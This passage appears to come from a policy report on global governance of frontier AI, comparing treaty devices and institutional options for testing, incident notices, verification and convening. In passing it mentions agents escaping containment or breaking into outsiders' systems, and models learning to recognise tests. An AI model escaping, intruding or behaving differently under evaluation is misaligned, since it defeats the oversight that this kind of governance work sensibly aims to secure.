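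A narrow global ban would meet most of these concerns. Governments could forbid anyone to publish a model if, once testers remove its safeguards, it exceeds an agreed threshold for help with biological weapons. Each country would set its own rules for models below the threshold. The ban would leave almost all existing open models alone, and Hugging Face hosted more than two million models in 2025. A cyber threshold would be harder to set. Security teams use open models to find flaws in their own systems, so a ban could weaken some hospitals' defences while attackers used stolen or closed models.

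Governments would have little time to agree. Casper and colleagues estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that the gap for Chinese models might grow to nine months. If a closed model passed the biological threshold this winter, an open model could probably pass it before the end of 2027.

The Chinese government might accept some limits. Xi Jinping's July speech called for encouraging open source and for security and control, and officials have not settled how to balance the two (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). China's October proposal would require a licence to export the weights of its most advanced models. The consultation ran until 15 November (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). ChinaTalk traces the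 draft to concerns about intellectual property and state security, so it should not be read as a safety rule for the rest of the world. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish their largest models before the rule is final.

### Treaties that leave room for differences

Governments have already written many treaties that fix some things and leave others open. Six devices from these treaties could be useful for AI.

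A *minimum floor* is a standard that every country must meet and may exceed. Under the Berne Convention, copyright in most works must last at least 50 years after the author's death, and the European Union and the United States have chosen 70. An AI treaty's floor for containment could require an air gap but allow supervised exceptions, and a cautious country could forbid the exceptions.

An *outcome-based rule* fixes a result and leaves the method open. The Kyoto Protocol limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions but let each country choose taxes, regulation or permit trading. This approach suits a fast-moving technology, since a rule such as "no agent under test may enter an outsider's system" does not go out of date when the software changes. Compliance is harder to check for rare disasters, because inspectors can't observe a 0.1% chance that an agent will escape in the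 way they can estimate a country's emissions each year. For these risks, governments would need to require some precautions as well.

*Mutual recognition* already works for medicine factories. The European Union and the United States accept each other's inspections under a 1998 agreement, revised in 2017. American officials assessed the regulators of the EU's member states one by one and finished in 2019. Rasser wants a new American agency for reviewing AI models to work towards such recognition with allies. Developers could then avoid repeating the same test in ten countries, but they would also look for the easiest tester. A lenient institute would therefore weaken the whole system unless the institutes regularly checked each other's work.

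*Notified exceptions* let a country depart from the common approach if it tells the others. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations allow a government to restrict travel more than the organisation recommends. If the restriction seriously disrupts international traffic, the government must report it within 48 hours and explain the health reasons. A similar rule for AI would have required the US government to explain the June order to its allies by Sunday evening. Many governments neglected this duty early in the Covid-19 pandemic, so the rule would not guarantee an explanation. Exceptions should also only allow stricter rules, because a country that could exempt itself from the containment floor would be the tenth country in the example.

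Longer deadlines help poorer countries to join. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, required rich countries to stop producing most chlorofluorocarbons by 1996 and gave developing countries until 2010. A fund paid for much of the change in developing countries. An AI treaty could give Kenya extra years to set up a regulator, but a long delay on containment rules would create a haven for risky training. To prevent this, the extra time could end as soon as a country hosts a data centre above an agreed size, and a similar fund could pay for the first inspectors.

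*Fast amendment procedures* keep a treaty's technical details current. Under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, most technical changes take effect automatically unless enough countries object by a deadline. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure to adopt new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, and the rules took effect in July 2004. That wait of about 18 months is short for a treaty, but if AI training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a compute threshold would be about 15 times too high by the time a correction took effect.

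An AI treaty could put such numbers in an annex that a technical committee can change within weeks. Some governments will dislike moving the decision further from their voters and will want a way to block changes. Under SOLAS, members can block an amendment if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors together own at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. Negotiators should not copy the second condition with computing power in place of ships, because the United States has enough of the world's AI computing capacity to block any amendment alone.

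## Dividing the work between existing and new bodies

Even a rule that has to be global may not need a new organisation. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide by November 2025, and says that 118 countries remain outside the international ones. Many bodies write AI principles, but no international body checks what a laboratory did before releasing a model.

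### Crowded jobs and empty ones

The OECD runs the only international scheme in which companies report on their own AI safety practices. The scheme is voluntary and follows a code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed in 2023. Its questions cover the code's 11 actions, including risk assessment and incident reporting. The first round brought in 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version to attract smaller firms. The OECD (2026) lists more than 50 organisations that have pledged to use this version, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, a preparatory school and the operator of the Paris metro. Anthropic and Meta were not on the list at launch.

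The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a binding treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, in 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it on the day it opened for signature. It obliges its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. But it lets them exclude national security and largely exempts research and development, so it covers little of the work inside a frontier laboratory.

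UNESCO's member states adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and the agency helps governments assess how ready they are to follow it. The United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. The G7 and G20 are regular meetings of governments with no permanent staff. The G20 is more useful than the G7 for frontier AI because both the United States and China belong to it. The AI summits that began at Bletchley in 2023 have produced declarations and company promises, such as the safety commitments developers made in Seoul.

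| Function | Who does it now | Legal force | Members | Access to developers | Overlap or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | The Panel, the International AI Safety Report | Advice only | Experts from all regions | None by right | Overlap |
| Convene states | The Dialogue, summits, G7, G20, OECD, WAICO, Security Council | None, except in the Security Council | From 7 countries to 193 | Companies attend if they wish | Overlap in planned meetings, gap in urgent ones |
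| Set standards | ISO and IEC, ITU, OECD, UNESCO, the Network, the EU | Voluntary, except in the EU | Mostly open to all | Developers help with drafting | Overlap in principles, gap in pass marks for dangerous abilities |
| Test models | National institutes, the EU's AI Office | Voluntary, except in the EU | The Network's ten members | By consent, or by right in the EU | Gap for most countries |
| Verify | The AI Office, for the EU market | Binding in the EU | 27 countries | By right in the EU | No international body |
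| Share incident reports | The OECD's monitor, EU and American state laws | Binding only at home | Varies | By law in a few places | No duty to warn other countries |
| Enforce | National governments, the EU | Binding at home | Each country for itself | Through national law | Gap where a developer's own government won't act |

Some of the overlap does little harm. The yearly assessments from the International AI Safety Report and the Panel may repeat each other, but they are unlikely to clash because Yoshua Bengio leads the Report and co-chairs the Panel. Overlap in standards is more worrying, because developers could pick the easiest test.

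### One organisation or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade and environmental agreements to compare one central body with several separate ones. A central body has more power. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking WTO rules. Separate bodies can work against each other. From 1987 the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are strong greenhouse gases, and governments did not agree to phase them down until 2016. Small ministries and civil society groups also struggle to send people to a dozen forums.

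The main objections to a central body are that it could take too long to negotiate and that it might fail. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a round of tariff cuts. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months. A central body would also give lobbyists a single target, although big companies can afford to attend every small forum too. If a prominent AI organisation failed, it could discredit later, better plans. A body with nearly universal membership also tends to have weak rules. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the country still withdrew.

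States and campaigners can also move an issue from one forum to another, which may help or hurt. Campaigners against landmines got their ban by leaving stalled UN talks for a new process. But rich countries used the same tactic to move intellectual property into the WTO, although poorer countries objected.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be worth having, but that a badly designed one might be worse than none. They recommend watching whether the existing bodies contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps on their own. Six years later, the bodies do reasonably well on the first two. Their rules differ but seldom conflict outright, and the governments and companies behind the Paris Call agreed to build on the Network instead of starting a rival. They do badly at filling gaps, since verification is still missing and Australia waited months for a warning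 about its own Medicare portal. This record supports adding something to fill the gaps, but it is a weak reason to merge the existing bodies.

Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to produce a single roadmap with six annexes, including a common framework for testing frontier models. Existing bodies would keep their work, and the Secretary-General would present three options for coordinating them, which could be a council, a mechanism linking UN agencies, or an observatory. They expect resistance from governments invested in the G7's process, citing the friction between a UN tax convention and a rival OECD framework. Their plan would reduce confusion, but there are no inspectors for it to coordinate.

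Meyer, in *Fragmentation and Governance Risk in International Energy*, makes the best case for narrow bodies. A broad organisation lets governments trade concessions across subjects, but it also lets one government block everything until it gets its way on a single point. In a broad AI body, for example, a government that wanted more chips could hold up incident warnings. If the work is spread over several bodies, deadlock in one doesn't stop the others.

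A 2023 literature review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos suggests that the work need not go entirely to existing bodies or entirely to new ones. It sorts 47 proposals for AI institutions into seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating regulation, enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies, doing research jointly, and sharing benefits. The IAEA appears as an example under four of the seven, so one organisation can combine different jobs. The table above omits joint research and benefit-sharing because neither checks a safety rule. They may still determine which governments join, because many put access to AI before safety.

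### Why Germany wanted a second energy agency

States sometimes create a new organisation even when an existing one already does the work. In January 2009, 75 countries founded the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). Its main sponsors were Germany, Spain and Denmark, all founding members of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which had worked on renewables for three decades. A cheaper model was available in the energy efficiency partnership that the G8 and other large economies created around the same time, which had its secretariat inside the IEA but a separate budget and no duty to answer to the IEA's board.

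Van de Graaf explains in *Fragmentation in Global Energy Governance* that the sponsors didn't trust the IEA. Their campaigners and companies thought that the oil, gas and nuclear industries had captured it. In 1998 the IEA forecast 47.7 gigawatts of wind power by 2020, a level the world reached in 2004. It raised the forecast to 104 gigawatts, which the world passed in 2008. The sponsors also had commercial motives, since seven of the ten largest wind turbine makers came from the three sponsoring countries.

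Germany first sought broad support for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), but the declaration that 154 countries adopted at its 2004 conference didn't mention the proposed agency. From 2007 Germany instead recruited willing governments one by one. The United States, China, Japan, Britain and India were not among the first signatories, but many of the absent countries joined once the agency was going ahead without them. The United States ratified in 2011, which a former International Energy Agency official called an easy way for the Obama administration to show a change of course. By September 2017 IRENA had 152 members (Overland and Reischl, 2018, *A place in the Sun?*).

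The agency struggled in its early years. Its members adopted a budget of $14 million for 2010 but had paid only about $5 million by June, so the agency froze its spending. Its first head resigned in October. The United Arab Emirates, which had won the headquarters with an offer of $136 million against Germany's $11 million, contributed more money. Overland and Reischl found that few members made voluntary contributions and that most of these came from the two host countries, Germany and the Emirates.

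The two agencies signed a cooperation agreement in 2012 and turned the IEA's database of renewable energy policies into a joint one. The IEA also gave renewables more staff and wrote more favorably about solar power, possibly because it now had a competitor. But the agencies kept duplicating work, such as long-term energy scenarios. *Competition, cooperation, and adaptation* (Downie, 2021) drew on 68 interviews with officials, who described constant competition for money and attention. The agencies cooperated most readily when they shared a goal that brought in funding and that neither could reach alone.

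The signatories of the September 2026 Call could take some encouragement from IRENA, because a coalition without the great powers founded a lasting organisation and most of those powers later joined. However, IRENA can't bind its members and requires very little of them. Its history suggests that the United States might eventually join an AI body that offers advice and shared data, but is poor evidence that it would admit inspectors. Even membership with so few obligations may not last. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave IRENA (IRENA, 2026).

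### Four ways to fill a gap

Governments can widen an existing body's mandate, house a new unit inside an existing body, turn an informal network into a formal one, or found a new organisation. Trying these options in that order makes sense because each usually costs more and takes longer than the one before.

A new AI body would need its own funding because the UN is short of money. The UN's members cut its regular budget for 2026 to about $3.45 billion, and in January Guterres warned that unpaid dues could cause its financial collapse. The General Assembly set up the Dialogue without any new money from that budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions. The American withdrawal from 66 organisations (Sobhan, 2026, *Trump withdraws US from 66 international organizations*) included major UN agencies. IRENA's core budget was about $16 million in 2012, while the IAEA spends about ten times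 that on safeguards.

#### Standards and testing

ISO and the ITU could write a standard for testing frontier models without any new mandate. Both have established procedures and wide membership, but ISO is slow and a single government can block a sensitive text at the ITU. The national institutes have the expertise. A unit inside the UN, such as the one Accascina proposes, would be open to every country, but it would start with few specialists and no access to models. Formalising the Network looks better, because a small secretariat could draft a testing method within months and ISO could turn it into a formal standard later.

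Engineers can say how many attempts a test needs, but governments have to decide which results are dangerous enough to delay a release, so the Network should leave that decision to them. A board that rates countries, as Trager suggests, could make the decision for its members. The board would be a new body, but an existing organization could host it. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, has its secretariat at the OECD in Paris but has its own membership, which includes China, a non-member of the OECD.

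AI already has a precedent for merging a new body with an existing one's work. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and the United States blocked it in the G7 the next year, as Cihon and colleagues recount. A successor, the Global Partnership on AI, started in 2020 with a secretariat at the OECD and merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024. The merger was probably easier because the OECD already hosted both.

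#### Incident notices

This gap would take the least new work to close. Since 2024 the UN has run a directory of government contacts for serious cyber incidents, and more than a hundred countries have named a contact. Governments could widen it to cover break-ins by AI agents. A message sent through it would have had a better chance of reaching the right Australian official than an email to a public inbox. The directory is cheap and already works, but it doesn't oblige anyone to send a warning, so governments would still have to agree to require one.

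Somebody also has to collect and study the full reports. The OECD has a suitable format and experienced staff, but Chinese developers might not send sensitive reports to an organisation of mostly rich Western countries. A unit housed at the OECD with its own board and members would be a fair compromise. Neither task seems to justify a new organisation.

#### Verification

If the IAEA's mandate were widened to cover AI, the work could draw on staff who know how to seal equipment, install cameras and negotiate with reluctant host countries, but they don't know much about chips or training runs. The bigger obstacle is legal, because two-thirds of the members have to accept any change to the Statute. A 1999 amendment that would only enlarge the Board has still not taken effect.

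A unit housed at the IAEA in Vienna could begin sooner than a new organisation. It could hire engineers and draw on the IAEA's inspection experience. It could also run trials at data centres whose owners agreed, but it would have no right to enter any site without consent. A separate budget and board would keep disputes about Iran's nuclear programme apart from those about AI chips.

The Network would be poorly suited to inspections because its institutes work for their own governments and China is not a member. American and Chinese officials could inspect each other's sites under a bilateral agreement without needing to be neutral, but other countries would have to trust their findings. Only a new organisation with its own treaty would combine independence with a right of access on behalf of all countries. This is also the slowest and most expensive option, so the Vienna unit would be a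 sensible first step even for governments that want a treaty organisation.

None of the four options would improve enforcement much, because even a new organisation could not make the American or Chinese government punish an AI laboratory.

### Who calls the meeting

The institution in the Call would also convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Existing UN bodies could already hold such a meeting. The Secretary-General can bring any threat to peace before the Security Council, and the veto doesn't apply to a vote on holding a meeting. The General Assembly can meet in emergency session within 24 hours if nine Security Council members or a majority of UN members request it. Governments could also let the Dialogue's chairs call an extra session, which would include the companies, though the Dialogue can't negotiate and must leave out military AI.

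The harder problem is finding out that a model has crossed the threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) notes that it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them. The US government may well know first, because an executive order would give it a "voluntary" look at certain models before any other partner. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that a classified threshold determines which models this covers. Other governments can't act on a threshold they aren't allowed to see, so an international one would have to be public or at least known to all members.

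World health law offers a workable procedure. A government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The WHO's head then consults a committee of experts and decides whether to declare one. This can take time if the experts hesitate, as they did over the new coronavirus in 2020. They were divided on 22 and 23 January, and the WHO's head did not declare an emergency until 30 January. For AI, governments could limit the expert stage to a few days and require a meeting if the experts had not reached a view by then.

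False alarms would soon wear out everyone's patience. Suppose testers check 30 new models a year against three thresholds, and each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm. Ninety checks would produce 1.8 false alarms a year on average. If a second institute had to confirm each alarm, and its errors were independent, the number would fall to:

90 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.036 a year, or about one every 28 years

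If two tests each independently catch 80% of the models that have crossed the threshold, only 64% will be caught when both tests must agree. The first alarm should therefore go in confidence to a small group of experts. The second test should use a different method, since two institutes running the same flawed test would make the same mistake.

Governments also wouldn't need to meet about every model. When one laboratory crosses a threshold, its competitors will probably follow within months. A meeting at the first crossing would give countries time to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software or tightening controls on the sale of synthetic DNA. A second meeting would make sense when a model that anyone can download nears the same level.

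### How to stop bodies duplicating each other

Relationship agreements set out who does what. The IAEA has had one with the UN since 1957, and reports to both the General Assembly and the Security Council. An AI inspectorate could copy this arrangement. Such agreements can create suspicion. In 1959 the IAEA and the WHO promised to consult each other on matters of common interest, and critics have long claimed that this gave the IAEA influence over research on radiation and health. Both organisations deny it. An AI agreement should state that neither side needs the other's consent to publish.

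One body can also *adopt another's standards*. A treaty might require developers to follow the Network's testing method instead of setting out its own. If the treaty always refers to the latest version, the method stays up to date, but countries outside the Network would be accepting changes they had no part in. Naming a dated version avoids this, but the method would soon be out of date. A reasonable compromise is to treat new versions like SOLAS amendments, which take effect unless enough countries object.

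A *joint committee* suits a subject that falls between two organisations. The UN's food agency and the WHO created the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963 to write food standards. Scientists on separate expert committees assess, for example, how much of a pesticide people can safely eat. Governments then negotiate the standard and can vote if they fail to agree. The Panel and the Network could supply the science for an AI committee in the same way.

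Codex also shows how a technical committee becomes political. Its standards were voluntary and fairly uncontroversial until 1995, when a WTO agreement made them a benchmark in trade disputes. In 2012 the members approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 votes to 67, but the EU, China and Russia kept their bans. If trade in AI came to depend on a committee's test, its members would fight over the test too, and a narrow vote would not persuade the countries that opposed it.

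A shared report form is the easiest measure to adopt. The OECD has aligned its new questionnaire with other risk management schemes and has separate questions for firms that build models and firms that only use them. Developers could file one report with the OECD, the European Commission and an international register, with a confidential annex for those entitled to see it. This would save work, but any error in the report would reach all three recipients, so at least one of them should check the answers.

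Review and expiry clauses deal with bodies that outlive their usefulness. Cihon and colleagues recommend them, along with founding texts that let members add or drop parts. An AI body could close after ten years unless its members renewed it. Downie's interviews suggest one drawback is that officials who have to keep proving their worth to donors spend time on visibility instead of work. A fixed budget for the whole period would reduce this problem. Expiry is also a bad idea for an inspectorate, since a country could wait for the inspections to end.

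### Which jobs belong together

The Call would give standard-setting, verification and convening to a single institution, and poorer countries may well expect it to promote AI too.

One body can often set standards and check compliance without much trouble. ICAO does both for aviation, and its auditors find out which rules don't work. But a body that does both may favour rules that are easy to check, or be slow to admit that its own test is bad. The second risk is serious for AI, because models may learn to recognise a test. Outside researchers should be able to challenge the test, and the people who write it shouldn't also certify that a laboratory has passed.

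Promotion is a worse fit for an agency that also judges safety. The United States split up its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1996, after a crash that killed 110 people, Congress removed the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote aviation. An AI agency that had spent years persuading ministries to adopt a model would find it awkward to announce that the model was dangerous. A former director of the International Energy Agency made a similar complaint about the International Renewable Energy Agency, telling Van de Graaf that agencies for one type of energy become lobbyists for it.

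The IAEA has survived while both promoting nuclear technology and inspecting its use. Its help with cancer treatment and crop research gives countries without reactors a reason to join and contribute funds. An AI inspectorate could offer similar help, such as training for regulators or time on secure computers for testing. This would make it more useful to its members without giving it a stake in selling AI. Large programmes to spread AI would be better left to development banks, the UN's agencies or WAICO.

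Convening meetings should be separate from verification in at least one respect. An inspector who knows that a finding will lead to a meeting of heads of government may be tempted to soften it, and a politician who wants a meeting may press for a finding. To protect both of them, a fixed rule would require inspectors to report a confirmed crossing to all members at the same time, and the chair to call a meeting within, say, 72 hours.
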